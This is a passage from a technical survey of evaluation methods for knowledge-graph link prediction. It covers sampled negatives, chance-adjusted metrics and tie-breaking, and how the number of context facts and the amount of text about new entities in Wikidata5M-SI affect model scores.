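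| Smallest NELL-995 inference graph | 225 | 4.4% | 0.027 |
| ILPC22-S inference graph | 6,653 | 0.15% | 0.0014 |
| All of FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 0.07% | 0.0007 |
| ILPC22-L inference graph | 29,246 | 0.03% | 0.0004 |

A model that has learned nothing gets a Hits@10 about 285 times higher against 50 sampled negatives than on the whole of FB15k-237.

### Fifty random negatives

The 51 candidates come from the original GraIL paper. Teru and colleagues ranked each test triple among 50 others, made by replacing one of its entities with a random one, and averaged Hits@10 over five runs. They also reported AUC-PR, which measures how well a model separates true triples from false ones. For AUC-PR they used one random negative per test triple, so guessing scores about 50%.

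Ott, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2024), in *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction*, attribute the use of sampling to GraIL's slowness. For every candidate, GraIL extracts the part of the graph between the candidate and the query entity, measures distances inside it and runs a neural network on the result. The third FB15k-237 dataset has 865 test triples and 2,501 entities in its inference graph, so ranking all entities for both ends of each triple takes about 4.3 million runs, compared with about 88,000 with sampling. The full ranking took Ott and colleagues 10 hours.

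Later papers copied the protocol, including some whose models were fast enough not to need it. *Inductive Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs using Path-based Neural Networks* (2023) lists five methods that did so. It also describes another protocol, which keeps both entities and ranks the possible relations between them. In that protocol n is the number of relations, so guessing gives a Hits@3 of 33% on a WN18RR dataset with 9 relations and 1.7% on an FB15k-237 dataset with 180. *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) still ranks against 50 random negatives to save computation. It repeats the draw five times, which makes the score less noisy but does not make the test harder.

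Sampling raises the score of a model that has learned something even more than it raises a random guesser's. Suppose a model ranks the right answer 291st out of 14,541, so 290 wrong answers (2%) score higher. If we draw 50 wrong answers at random, the number that outrank the right one follows a hypergeometric distribution, as *Are We Wasting Time?* (2024) points out. Here the average is one. The right answer therefore usually comes first, second or third in the sample, and it almost always counts as a top-ten hit despite its full rank of 291st. An answer ranked about 2,800th still has a 50% chance of making the sampled top ten.

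Most randomly sampled wrong answers are also of the wrong type. For the genre of *Star Wars*, a random sample may contain countries, artists and professions. To find out how much this matters, Ott and colleagues wrote a baseline that learns only which entities are of a suitable type for each end of a relation. It uses overlaps between relations: if the entities that have a capital also have a currency, anything with a capital is a plausible subject for *currency*. The baseline ignores the entity in the query, so it would give the same list of possible spouses for everyone.

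This baseline had an average Hits@10 of 0.938 against random negatives on the four FB15k-237 datasets, higher than any of the 13 published methods in the comparison. It scored 0.300 against all entities. The table compares it with two of those methods, NodePiece, which builds an entity's vector mainly from the types of relation attached to it, and AnyBURL, which learns explicit rules like the one about actors and film countries.

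| Candidates (average Hits@10, FB15k-237 datasets) | Type-only baseline | NodePiece | AnyBURL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random negatives | 0.938 | 0.926 | 0.753 |
| 50 negatives of a suitable type | not reported | 0.593 | 0.661 |
| All entities in the inference graph | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.584 |

NodePiece was the best published method under random sampling but scored below five others under full ranking. Ott and colleagues suspect that it mostly learns types. NBFNet, a neural network that spreads information outwards from the query entity, however, did well under both protocols.

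The middle row of the table uses a compromise for slow models. For each query, Ott and colleagues chose 50 negatives that fit the relation. If the test triple says that Oasis plays indie rock, the negatives for Oasis include AC/DC and Katy Perry, and those for indie rock include pop rock and death metal. The models came out in nearly the same order as under the full ranking. However, random guessing would still score 19.6%, and a negative that fits the relation is more likely to be a true answer missing from the graph, as pop rock might be for Oasis.

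Full ranking is also an easy test if the graph is tiny. On the NELL-995 inference graph with 225 entities, the type-only baseline reached a Hits@10 of 0.835 when every entity was ranked. On the three larger NELL-995 versions, it scored between 0.049 and 0.129.

### Correcting for chance

Since chance depends on n, one remedy is to measure how far a model gets above it. Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, start from the mean rank (MR), the plain average of the ranks. A mean rank of 10 is excellent among a million candidates and no better than guessing among 20. With n candidates, a random ordering gives an expected rank of (n + 1)/2. Averaging this over all queries gives E[MR], the mean rank of a guesser, and the adjusted mean rank index is

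AMRI = 1 − (MR − 1) / (E[MR] − 1).

A perfect model scores 1 on the adjusted mean rank index, random guessing scores 0 on average, and a model that always ranks the right answer last scores −1. A mean rank of 10 gives an index of about 0.05 with 20 candidates and 0.99998 with a million.

For ILPC 2022, Galkin and colleagues rank every entity in the inference graph and report AMRI alongside MRR and Hits@k for k = 1, 3, 5, 10 and 100. They provide two baselines, NodePiece alone and NodePiece with a graph neural network, which also uses information from an entity's neighbours.

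| ILPC22-S | NodePiece alone | With graph neural network |
|---|---|---|
| MRR | 0.038 | 0.133 |
| Hits@10 | 9.2% | 25.1% |
| Hits@100 | 46.8% | 47.1% |
| AMRI | 0.666 | 0.730 |

The network more than tripled the MRR but raised AMRI only slightly. An AMRI of 0.730 is weaker than it sounds, because it means the right answer is on average 13.5% of the way down the list, at about rank 900 of 6,653. AMRI also depends heavily on the worst ranks, while MRR depends on the best. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Moon, Kang and Ko, 2026) compares a model with ranks 1, 2 and 50 to one with ranks 2, 2 and 5. The first model has the higher MRR, 0.51 against 0.40, but with 100 candidates per query it would have the lower AMRI, 0.66 against 0.96.

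Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, apply the same idea to MRR and Hits@k. If M is the score and E[M] is its value under guessing, the adjusted score is (M − E[M]) / (1 − E[M]). They tested it on datasets that ranged from Nations, with 14 entities, to WN18RR, with about 40,000. An embedding model called TuckER had a higher MRR on Nations than on WN18RR, but after the adjustment it did better on WN18RR. With 14 candidates, guessing alone gives an MRR of about 0.23. (Their formula for the expected MRR, ln n / (n − 1), treats ranks as continuous and comes out a little low for small n. For 51 candidates it gives 0.079 instead of 0.089.)

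The adjustment corrects for chance but doesn't make two tests equally hard. With thousands of candidates, E[M] is so close to zero that the adjusted MRR is almost the same as the original. With 51 random candidates, the type-only baseline's Hits@10 drops only from 0.938 to 0.923, because its high score came from an easy test rather than from chance. No formula can turn a sampled score into a full ranking's score, so a paper has to report how many candidates it ranked and how it chose them.

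### Tied scores

The rule for breaking ties can affect results more than the model does. In the extreme case, a model that gives every candidate the same score looks perfect if the right answer is placed first among the ties. In *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found a milder form of this problem in published models. For one FB15k-237 query, ConvKB gave 8,520 wrong answers the same score as the right one. In ConvKB and a related model, CapsE, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero did so to about 90% of the internal values, which made many different triples indistinguishable.

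The CapsE paper reported an MRR of 0.523 on FB15k-237, against 0.325 for ConvE. When Sun and colleagues re-ran CapsE, they got 0.511 with the correct answer placed first among tied candidates, 0.150 with it placed randomly among them and 0.134 with it placed last. With random placement, CapsE scored less than half as much as ConvE, which had almost no ties.

Sun and colleagues recommend placing the correct answer at random among the candidates with the same score. Berrendorf and colleagues prefer the average of the best and worst possible ranks, which gives the same result every time, and ILPC 2022 uses this rule. Rossi and colleagues expect the two rules to agree on a large test set. This holds for the mean rank but not for MRR or Hits@10. If a model gives all 51 candidates the same score, the averaging rule ranks the correct answer 26th on every query, so MRR is 0.038 and Hits@10 is zero.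 Random placement gives an expected MRR of 0.089 and Hits@10 of 19.6%.

Tests on new entities are especially prone to tied scores, because models that can handle new entities often store nothing about individual ones. Suppose the only recorded fact about each of two new actors is a part in Film1. Such a model cannot tell them apart, so it must score them equally as answers to any query about someone else.

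### Questions with several right answers

Filtered ranking removes the other recorded answers to a query from the candidates, so n varies between queries. This is why E[MR] is an average over queries. On the toy graph, (?, citizenOf, Norway) starts with eight candidates, and if Cleo is the answer, filtering out Ana and Ben leaves six.

Correct answers that are missing from the graph still lower a model's score. Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li (2025) estimated the size of this effect in *On Large-Scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion*. They trained four embedding models on a random tenth of a large Freebase dataset and scored the same predictions twice, filtering first with the facts in that tenth and then with the full dataset. Filtering with the full dataset raised MRR by between 3.9% and 7.0% across the models and two versions of the data. TransE's MRR, for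 example, rose from 0.73 to 0.77. The true effect is probably larger, since the full dataset is incomplete too. It is also likely to be larger for new entities, because there has been little time to add facts about them to the graph.

Zhao, Conia and colleagues (2025), in *AgREE*, ran into this problem while testing a language-model agent that searches the web for facts about new entities. For the occupation of Joseph W. Oxley, the agent listed politician, sheriff, judge and lawyer. The answer in the test triple was lawyer, so Hits@1 counted a miss, although he had been both a politician and a sheriff. They propose a "relation-aware" Hits@N, which uses the largest number of answers that any entity has for a relation in training to decide which queries count towards each N. As printed, the rule includes every query when N is 1, so Hits@1 should stay the same. But their Hits@1 on Wikidata5M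 rose from 67.2% to 82.4%, so the experiments probably used a different condition. The rule may also leave very few queries, since the two Hits@1 figures on their set of new entities are 88.9% and 55.6%, which are 8/9 and 5/9.

### Averaging over heads and tails

The usual MRR averages the reciprocal ranks of the head and tail queries, but Berrendorf and colleagues describe a protocol that averages each triple's two ranks before taking the reciprocal. For ranks of 1 and 99, the usual method gives 0.505 and the other gives 0.02.

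Head and tail queries often differ greatly in difficulty. A person usually has one or two citizenships, but a country has millions of citizens, so to answer (?, citizenOf, Norway) the model must pick out one particular Norwegian. Zhao, Conia and colleagues test only tail queries on Wikidata5M because so many of its relations have this shape. Their scores are therefore not comparable with scores averaged over head and tail queries, even on the same graph with the same candidates. If a model had an MRR of 0.8 on tails and 0.1 on heads, its score would be 0.8 in a tail-only evaluation and 0.45 in one that averaged both.

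The average over test triples hides differences between relations too. A few relations account for most of Freebase's triples, so they dominate the score. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues recommend also computing the MRR separately for each relation and averaging the results, which gives rare relations the same weight as common ones.

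## Varying the facts given about a new entity

Designers of tests on new entities also have to decide how much information to give the model about them. If the amount never changes, the score doesn't show whether the model used the information. Wikidata5M-SI, a semi-inductive benchmark with 1,000 hidden long-tail entities, therefore repeats the same queries with different numbers of context facts.

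### Eleven facts about Sam Witwer

For each unseen entity, Kochsiek and Gemulla keep the 11 facts whose relations occur most often in the graph. When one of these facts is the query, a k-shot task supplies k of the other ten, again starting with the most common relations. They reason that people who add an entity to a graph are more likely to record its type or country than, say, its publisher or military branch.

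The validation set includes the actor Sam Witwer. His facts, apparently listed from the most common relation to the least common, are that he is human, is an American citizen, is a musician and an actor, was born in Glenview, has the given names Samuel and Sam, and belongs to the casts of *Battlestar Galactica*, *Being Human*, *Star Wars: The Force Unleashed II* and *The Mist*. For the query (Sam Witwer, place of birth, ?), the context grows as follows.

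| Shots | Context facts |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Instance of: human |
| 3 | Instance of: human; country of citizenship: United States; occupation: musician |
| 10 | All of his facts except the place of birth |

With no context and no text, a model has only the relation, so it gives the same list of birthplaces for every new entity. The single fact in the one-shot task hardly helps, because it is already clear from the query that Witwer is a person. With three facts, the model can favour American towns. With ten, it also has his names and the four productions, but it still has to pick Glenview out of all the towns in the United States.

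The benchmark's code repository, uma-pi1's *wikidata5m-si*, contains a script that generates these tasks for any k from 0 to 10. Every query gives the new entity and has a known entity as its answer. Wikidata links productions to their actors, so when Sam Witwer is the new entity and *The Mist* is the answer, the query is (?, cast member, Sam Witwer). The benchmark doesn't include the reverse query, (*The Mist*, cast member, ?), where the model would have to rank Witwer above millions of known entities.

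The three-shot context includes the one-shot context, and the benchmark uses the same 5,500 test queries at every k. If a trained model scores higher with three facts than with one, the improvement must come from the two extra facts.

Many papers use "shot" to count examples of a relation instead of facts about an entity. Hubert and colleagues give the usual definition of few-shot link prediction, in which K is the number of known examples of a new relation. A three-shot test of this kind might supply three pairs linked by citizenOf, such as Ana and Norway, and ask about the citizenship of other people, all of whom the model has already seen. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports that few-shot research still mainly concerns relations. *KGPFN* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a foundation model that uses both kinds of context. For (Dag, citizenOf, ?),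 it would receive the facts around Dag as well as true and false examples of citizenOf. Scores at the same k are not comparable across these designs, because the number of relation examples does not show how many facts the model has about Dag.

### How a model without text uses the facts

An embedding model has to make a vector for a new entity from the context facts. The earlier TransE example, in which a head's vector plus a relation's vector should equal the tail's vector, can illustrate two methods. Suppose the trained vectors are (2, 1) for Norway, (2, −1) for Chile, (1, −1) for Film2, (2, 0) for citizenOf and (1, 0) for actedIn. Dag is new, and the only context fact is (Dag, actedIn, Film2).

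*Folding in* resumes training for the new entity alone. The model starts from a vector that all entities share and adjusts it to fit the context facts, while every other vector stays fixed. Suppose the shared vector is (0, 0.5). With no context, adding citizenOf gives (2, 0.5), which is closer to Norway than to Chile. To fit the context fact exactly, Dag's vector would have to be (0, −1), so that adding actedIn gives Film2. A training step that covers half of this distance moves Dag to (0, −0.25). Adding citizenOf then gives (2, −0.25), and Chile ranks first. A step that covers a quarter of the distance moves Dag only to (0, 0.125), and Norway still ranks first. Kochsiek and Gemulla applied folding in to ComplEx, which multiplies vectors instead of adding them, and trained for a single pass over the context.

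*Neighbourhood averaging* computes the new entity's vector directly. For each context fact, the model combines the relation's vector with the neighbour's vector, then averages the results. In the example, Film2 minus actedIn gives (0, −1), so the query gives exactly Chile's vector. The benchmark study used the version that Albooyeh and colleagues had developed for DistMult, another model that multiplies vectors.

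HittER, the third of the study's models that used no text, is a transformer, a neural network that processes a list of items together. The list contains the query entity and its neighbours. A new entity has no vector, so the model receives a mask (a placeholder for an unknown item) instead and has to rely on the neighbours.

The table shows their MRR in 2023. "Known, long tail" covers queries about entities from the training graph that have at most ten facts.

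| Model | Known, all | Known, long tail | 0 shots | 1 shot | 3 shots | 5 shots | 10 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx, folded in | 0.308 | 0.523 | 0.124 | 0.151 | 0.176 | 0.190 | 0.206 |
| DistMult, neighbourhood average | 0.294 | 0.512 | – | 0.171 | 0.246 | 0.295 | 0.333 |
| HittER | 0.284 | 0.512 | 0.019 | 0.105 | 0.153 | 0.179 | 0.221 |

All three models improved each time they were given more facts, but the same facts helped them by very different amounts. Ten facts raised folded-in ComplEx's score by 0.082, while neighbourhood averaging gained 0.162 between one fact and ten. One possible reason is that a single pass of training leaves a new entity's vector too close to the shared one, as in the example with the short step.

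A model's gain also depends on its starting score. HittER improved far more than ComplEx between zero and ten shots, but their scores at ten shots were similar. With no context, HittER scored almost nothing, while ComplEx reached 0.124 using only its shared vector and the relation. Much of HittER's early gain may therefore come from general tendencies, such as which answers are common for a relation, that ComplEx could already use without any facts.

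### Comparing entities with equally few facts

At ten shots, neighbourhood averaging scored 0.333 on new entities, while the same model scored 0.294 on the ordinary transductive test. The two tests use different kinds of entity, so the higher score does not show that the model handles new entities better than the ones it trained on.

A transductive test includes many queries about popular entities, and these are often hard, such as finding one particular Norwegian among millions. Kochsiek and Gemulla also point out that models are better at predicting the first value for a relation, such as a person's birthplace, than at adding to several known values, such as a person's awards. Popular entities produce many queries of the harder kind.

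A fairer comparison restricted the transductive test to queries about entities with at most ten facts. The averaging model's MRR on these was 0.512, so its ten-shot score on new entities was about two thirds of its score on comparable known ones, and folded-in ComplEx reached only about two fifths. The overall average doesn't show this gap because it mixes easy and hard queries. For example, if a third of the transductive queries were about entities with at most ten facts, the rest would have to average only 0.185 to give the overall MRR of 0.294.

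The comparison is still approximate. The long-tail figure pools entities with one to ten facts, whereas the one-shot score should ideally be compared with known entities that have one fact. The new entities originally had 11 to 20 facts, and their queries favour common relations, which may be easier or harder than average. But a shortage of facts cannot explain much of the gap at ten shots, because the known entities had no more than ten either. The gap probably arises because training adjusts a known entity's vector and those of its neighbours many times, while a new entity's vector has to come from a quick calculation.

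The same kind of misleading comparison can arise in event graphs. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Shared Patterns to Individual Evidence*, tested a model called INSPIRE on the ICEWS and GDELT graphs. Its MRR on ICEWS14 was 0.226 for queries involving at least one entity with no earlier facts and 0.431 for all test queries. On GDELT the order was reversed, with 0.162 for queries involving new entities and 0.108 overall. The overall figure includes many queries about very active entities, and the ranking was unfiltered, so every other correct answer could push down the expected one. The higher score for new entities therefore doesn't mean that they are easy to predict.

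### Which facts help

Supplying the most common relations first is realistic, but it usually gives the model the least specific facts. Knowing that Witwer is human narrows the 4.6 million entities in the training graph to about 1.8 million, while knowing that he was in *The Mist* narrows them to its cast. A common relation can still be informative. If a new entity is an instance of *commune of France*, its country is obviously France.

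Kochsiek and Gemulla repeated the experiment with two other orders, one starting with the least common relations and one random. They report the effect in most detail for KGT5-context, a language model that takes the query and context facts as text, including entity names, and generates the name of the answer. The table also includes neighbourhood averaging, which uses no text.

| Model | Relations supplied | 1 shot | 3 shots | 5 shots |
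|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGT5-context | Most common | 0.217 | 0.236 | 0.259 |
| KGT5-context | Random | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.281 |
| KGT5-context | Least common | 0.253 | 0.273 | 0.290 |
| DistMult, neighbourhood average | Most common | 0.171 | 0.246 | 0.295 |
| DistMult, neighbourhood average | Random | 0.215 | 0.303 | 0.318 |
| DistMult, neighbourhood average | Least common | 0.217 | 0.299 | 0.323 |

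KGT5-context scored almost as well with one fact with an uncommon relation as with five facts with common ones (0.253 against 0.259). Kochsiek and Gemulla conclude that less common relations make better context, because they give details instead of high-level categories. Every model did worst with the most common relations, which is strong evidence that they are the worst choice. The evidence that the rarest are the best is weaker, because they beat a random choice for KGT5-context and HittER but were practically equal to it for neighbourhood averaging and folded-in ComplEx.

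The toy example shows that generic facts can make predictions worse as well as take up space. Suppose Dag has three more context facts that hold for everyone in the graph, so each points to the average position, (0, 0.5). Averaging these with the (0, −1) from Film2 gives (0, 0.125), and the top answer changes from Chile back to Norway. All four facts are true, but the three generic ones outweigh the useful one.

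The experiment probably understates the value of rare relations. The benchmark keeps only the 11 facts with the most common relations for each entity, so an entity that started with 20 facts has already lost the nine with the rarest relations, and "least common" means the least common of those left. The published numbers are also somewhat noisy. For ComplEx with the most common relations, the scores are 0.176 at three shots and 0.190 at five in the main results, but 0.161 and 0.168 in the context-selection results for what should be the same setting. These differences are about as large as the effect of choosing different facts for that model.

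Selection matters much less when the model has room for many facts. *Enhancing Knowledge Graph Completion with Entity Neighborhood and Relation Context* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends KGT5-context to use up to 50 facts about the query entity and 50 other examples of the relation. It groups the facts by relation and takes one from each group, so for LeBron James it would choose one child and one occupation instead of two children. On the transductive Wikidata5M test, the selection rules for facts and examples together reached an MRR of 0.386, and random choices reached 0.382. A random choice of up to 50 facts already includes everything about a little-known entity, so a better rule can add little.

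### When facts arrive over time

Published results on Wikidata5M-SI after 2023 are hard to find, but event graphs offer a different way to vary the number of facts. An entity starts with no facts and gains them as events occur, so nobody has to choose their order. Zhang and colleagues tracked the entities that first appeared during the test period and grouped the queries whose answer was one of these entities by how many earlier facts that entity had. INSPIRE also uses the entities' names, so it has some information about an entity even when there are no earlier facts.

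| Earlier facts about the answer | ICEWS14: queries (entities) | ICEWS05-15: queries (entities) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,375 (1,040) | 2,043 (1,593) |
| 1 | 233 (185) | 751 (580) |
| 2–5 | 330 (143) | 1,885 (591) |
| 6–10 | 136 (34) | 1,241 (297) |
| More than 10 | 126 (20) | 6,329 (198) |

On ICEWS05-15, which covers 11 years, INSPIRE's MRR was 0.343 for entities with more than ten earlier facts, compared with 0.288 for all new entities. Unlike the increase on Wikidata5M-SI, this one cannot be attributed to the extra facts alone, because the set of entities also changes. Only 198 of the 1,593 new entities ever had more than ten facts before a query, and they are likely to be prominent people and organisations that appear in predictable events. These 198 entities also account for just over half of the queries. When Zhang and colleagues weighted entities equally instead of queries, the MRR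 in this group fell to 0.240.

The natural order shows which values of k matter in practice. On ICEWS18, 70% of the queries whose answer was a new entity came before that entity had any facts, while on ICEWS05-15, 83% came after it had at least one. A benchmark that reports only ten-shot scores would miss most of the difficulty on ICEWS18.

These graphs also test the direction that Wikidata5M-SI leaves out. INSPIRE's MRR on ICEWS14 was 0.280 when the query was about a new entity and the answer was a known entity, but 0.168 when the new entity was the answer. The other two ICEWS graphs showed the same pattern, but on GDELT finding the new entity was easier. A benchmark that tests only one direction could therefore mislead readers about a model's performance in the other.

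Facts about an event can also repeat each other. In ICEWS14, the airbag maker Takata had six recorded facts before one of the test queries, two of which recorded identical demands from the US government. INSPIRE discounts such repetition by counting k identical facts as k/(1 + 0.5k) and k completely different facts as k/1.5. Six identical facts therefore count as 1.5 and six different ones as 4. With the discount, MRR over all test queries rose by 0.002 to 0.005 on the four graphs. On queries involving new entities, it rose slightly on ICEWS14 and ICEWS05-15 but fell from 0.195 to 0.188 on ICEWS18 and from 0.193 to 0.162 on GDELT.

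### What a rising score leaves open

If the queries stay the same and the score rises with k, the number of facts given, the model must be using the context. A flat curve is harder to interpret. In *Learning to Extrapolate Knowledge*, Baek, Lee and Hwang (2020) built an earlier k-shot test from FB15k-237 and trained their model, GEN, on simulated new entities. Its MRR was 0.367 with one fact and 0.382 with three. When they trained it on three-fact tasks and tested it with five, the MRR was 0.370. GEN might need only one fact to identify the entity, or it might get most of its score by predicting common answers and make little use of any fact. A zero-shot score would help to separate these explanations, but their tests start at one fact. They also use the facts left out of the context as queries, so the test set changes with k.

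Even a steep curve doesn't show how the model uses the facts. To predict Witwer's birthplace, one model might use his American citizenship to switch from a list of the world's most common birthplaces to a list of the most common American ones. Another might also compare him with actors who have similar careers and infer where such people tend to come from. Both would improve as k grows, although the first would give every American the same list.

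The Wikidata5M-SI results suggest that, as models are given more facts about a new entity, they improve more at ranking the correct answer in the top ten than at ranking it first. Between one shot and ten, the Hits@10 of neighbourhood averaging rose from 27.0% to 56.4%, but its Hits@1 rose only from 11.5% to 20.9%. This would fit a model that learns what kind of entity it has been given, or one that makes good inferences but cannot choose between several plausible answers.

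To tell these apart, a designer has to change the content of the facts without changing how many there are. If the designer moves Dag from Film2 to Film1, as in the earlier example, a model that uses the fact only as a sign that Dag is an actor should not change its answer. Both versions are one-shot tasks, so a curve over k would not show the difference between them.

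## Varying the text given about a new entity

New entities usually have a name, and many also have a short text, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article. If the text contains the answer to a query, a model can find it by reading, without inferring anything from the graph. Wikidata5M-SI therefore repeats its queries at three text levels. At the level Kochsiek and Gemulla call atomic, the model gets no text and has to reason from the graph alone. At the mention level, it also gets each entity's name, and at the description level, it gets a short biography or summary as well.

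Each level requires a different ability. To use a name, a model has to have learned what names suggest. In *Friendly Neighbors*, Kochsiek, Saxena and colleagues (2023) give the example of *Yambaó*, a Mexican film. From the film's title alone, a model identified the right part of the world but mistook the film for music, with the genre Latin pop among its top answers. To use a description, a model has to find the relevant phrase and match it to an entity in the graph, a task known as information extraction.

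### What Sam Witwer's name and description give away

Witwer's description gives his full name and date of birth, identifies him as an American actor and musician, and lists many of his roles, including parts in *Battlestar Galactica* and *Being Human*. Kochsiek and Gemulla labelled each of the 11 facts about him by whether the text contains the answer, lets a reader deduce it, or does neither.

| Relation | Answer | Name | Description |
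|---|---|---|---|
| instance of | human | deducible | deducible |
| country of citizenship | United States | neither | deducible |
| occupation | musician | neither | contained |
| occupation | actor | neither | contained |
| place of birth | Glenview | neither | neither |
| given name | Samuel | deducible | contained |
| given name | Sam | contained | deducible |
| cast member | *Battlestar Galactica* | neither | contained |
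| cast member | *Being Human* | neither | contained |
| cast member | *Star Wars: The Force Unleashed II* | neither | deducible |
| cast member | *The Mist* | neither | neither |

The name helps with only three of the 11 facts, and two of those are about the name itself. The description covers nine, including the sequel to *The Force Unleashed*, which counts as deducible because the description mentions his role in the first game. The other two facts, Glenview and *The Mist*, would still require inference from the graph or outside knowledge.

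Witwer's description is unusually complete. Kochsiek and Gemulla applied the same labels to 100 triples from the validation set, and the entity's description was enough to decide just over half of them.

| Answer is | In the name | In the description |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | 10% | 44% |
| Deducible | 7% | 10% |
| Neither | 83% | 46% |

The 44% comes from a sample of 100, so it could be off by about ten points in either direction. Even so, a large part of the benchmark tests reading comprehension once descriptions are available.

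### How SimKGC and KGT5 handle an unseen entity

Text-based models don't need a stored vector for an entity because they compute what they need from the text given about it. The two main text-based models in the benchmark do this in different ways.

SimKGC (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses two copies of the pretrained language model BERT. For (Sam Witwer, place of birth, ?), the first copy encodes the text about Witwer and the name of the relation as one vector. The second encodes the text about each candidate, such as Glenview, as its own vector. SimKGC ranks the candidates by their cosine similarity to the first vector, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It can handle a new entity because the first copy can encode any text. The candidates' vectors don't depend on the query, so the model computes them once for the whole graph, which took about 40 minutes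 for 4.6 million entities.

KGT5 generates the answer's name token by token instead of comparing candidates. In *Sequence-to-Sequence Knowledge Graph Completion and Question Answering*, Saxena, Kochsiek and Gemulla (2022) turn each query into a line of text made up of the entity's name, the relation's name and an instruction to predict the tail. To produce a ranking, they sample many answers from the model, match them to entities and score each entity by the probability of generating its name. Entities that are never sampled get the lowest possible score. In Wikidata5M-SI, the answer is always a known entity, so the new entity's name appears only in KGT5's input.

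The two models also differ in their pretraining. KGT5 starts from random weights, so it learns only from the training graph and the text supplied with it. SimKGC starts from BERT, whose pretraining text may have included articles about the test entities.

Neither model can use context facts, but KGT5-context, the extended version from *Friendly Neighbors*, adds up to 100 facts about the query entity to the input. The table shows the Wikidata5M-SI results for these models and for neighbourhood averaging, the best model without text. "Known, long tail" again means entities from the training graph with at most ten facts.

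| Model | Text | Known, long tail (MRR) | 0 shots | 1 shot | 10 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood averaging | None | 0.512 | – | 0.171 | 0.333 |
| Neighbourhood averaging | Name | 0.535 | – | 0.187 | 0.280 |
| SimKGC | Name | 0.361 | 0.220 | – | – |
| KGT5 | Name | 0.542 | 0.310 | – | – |
| KGT5-context | Name | 0.678 | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.311 |
| Neighbourhood averaging | Description | 0.585 | – | 0.278 | 0.292 |
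| SimKGC | Description | 0.663 | 0.403 | – | – |
| KGT5 | Description | 0.728 | 0.470 | – | – |
| KGT5-context | Description | 0.777 | 0.417 | 0.420 | 0.437 |

KGT5 scored 0.310 when given only a new entity's name, almost as high as neighbourhood averaging with ten facts (0.333). It scored 0.470 when given a description and no facts, the best result on new entities in the study. Pretraining cannot explain this, because KGT5 had none. KGT5 still scored far higher, 0.728, on known entities with few facts, so text narrows the gap between new and known entities but does not close it.

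### How much of the score comes from reading

Kochsiek and Gemulla also checked how KGT5 did on the labelled validation triples. When the description contained the answer, KGT5 ranked it first about 70% of the time. As a rough estimate, if 44% of queries have the answer in the description and KGT5 gets 70% of them right, these queries contribute about 31 points to its test-set Hits@1 of 43.0%. The other 56% of queries contribute about 12 points, so KGT5 got roughly one in five of them right. On this estimate, the description contained the answer for almost three quarters of the queries KGT5 got right.

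The pattern is reversed for names. KGT5's Hits@1 with names was 26.3%, although only 17% of answers were contained in the name or deducible from it. Even if KGT5 got all of those 17% right, about nine points must have come from queries where the name didn't help. A model can get some of these right by giving the most common answer for the relation.

Text also affects Hits@1 and Hits@10 differently. With a description, KGT5 ranked the right answer in the top ten for 54.4% of queries. Neighbourhood averaging, with ten facts and no text, did so slightly more often but ranked the answer first only half as often. Facts about a person narrow down the plausible answers, but a sentence that contains the answer identifies it. A large gain in Hits@1 with little change in Hits@10 is therefore a sign that a model may be extracting answers from text.

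### Why extra facts add little to a description

Ten context facts raised KGT5-context's MRR from 0.220 to 0.311 with names, but only from 0.417 to 0.437 with descriptions. This seems to be because descriptions already contain much of the same information. For the query about Witwer's birthplace, the description covers nine of the ten context facts, and the only new one is that he was in *The Mist*. For the same reason, the advantage of rarer facts almost disappears with descriptions. Replacing one common fact with a rarer one raised the MRR only from 0.420 to 0.423.

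The models are also poor at combining text with graph facts. When an entity had ten facts, adding text lowered the score of neighbourhood averaging from 0.333 to 0.280 with names and 0.292 with descriptions. That model uses a separate language model to turn the text into a vector, and a single layer to merge it with the entity's graph vector. The text helps when there is only one fact, but apparently interferes with the graph information when there are ten.

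During training, KGT5-context was always given an entity's neighbours and came to rely on them. At zero shots, when the entity has no facts, it therefore did worse than plain KGT5, although the two inputs contain the same information. Kochsiek and Gemulla retrained KGT5-context, hiding all of the context in a quarter of the training examples, supplying between one and ten neighbours in another quarter, and leaving the context complete in the rest.

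| Model (MRR) | Names, all known entities | Names, new entities (0 shots) | Descriptions, all known entities | Descriptions, new entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGT5 | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.364 | 0.470 |
| KGT5-context | 0.374 | 0.220 | 0.420 | 0.417 |
| KGT5-context, partly hidden | 0.366 | 0.283 | 0.418 | 0.449 |

Hiding context barely lowered performance on known entities and recovered more than half of the loss on new ones. Plain KGT5 was still better on new entities and much worse on known ones, so the trade-off remained. With names, the retrained model matched KGT5 only when it had all ten facts. KGT5-context would have ranked well ahead of KGT5 on a benchmark of only known entities, and behind it on a benchmark of only new ones.

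Later work suggests that the difficulty is not specific to new entities. *Leveraging Graph Structure in Seq2Seq Models for Knowledge Graph Link Prediction* (2026) compares KGT5-context with KGT5 on the three CoDEx graphs, where all the entities are known. KGT5-context scored lower on the small graph (0.277 against 0.344) and the medium one (0.271 against 0.276), but higher on the large one (0.292 against 0.267). The paper's hypothesis is that a long, partly redundant list of facts interferes with the part of the model that generates the answer.

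### Earlier tests that relied on text

Wikidata5M-SI takes its text from Wikidata5M, which Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019) built for *KEPLER*. They matched Wikidata entities to their English Wikipedia pages, used the first section of each page as the description, and discarded entities that had no page or a description of fewer than five words. Every entity in the dataset is therefore notable enough to have an article, unlike many new entities, so a test with descriptions measures how well a model does once someone has written about the entity.

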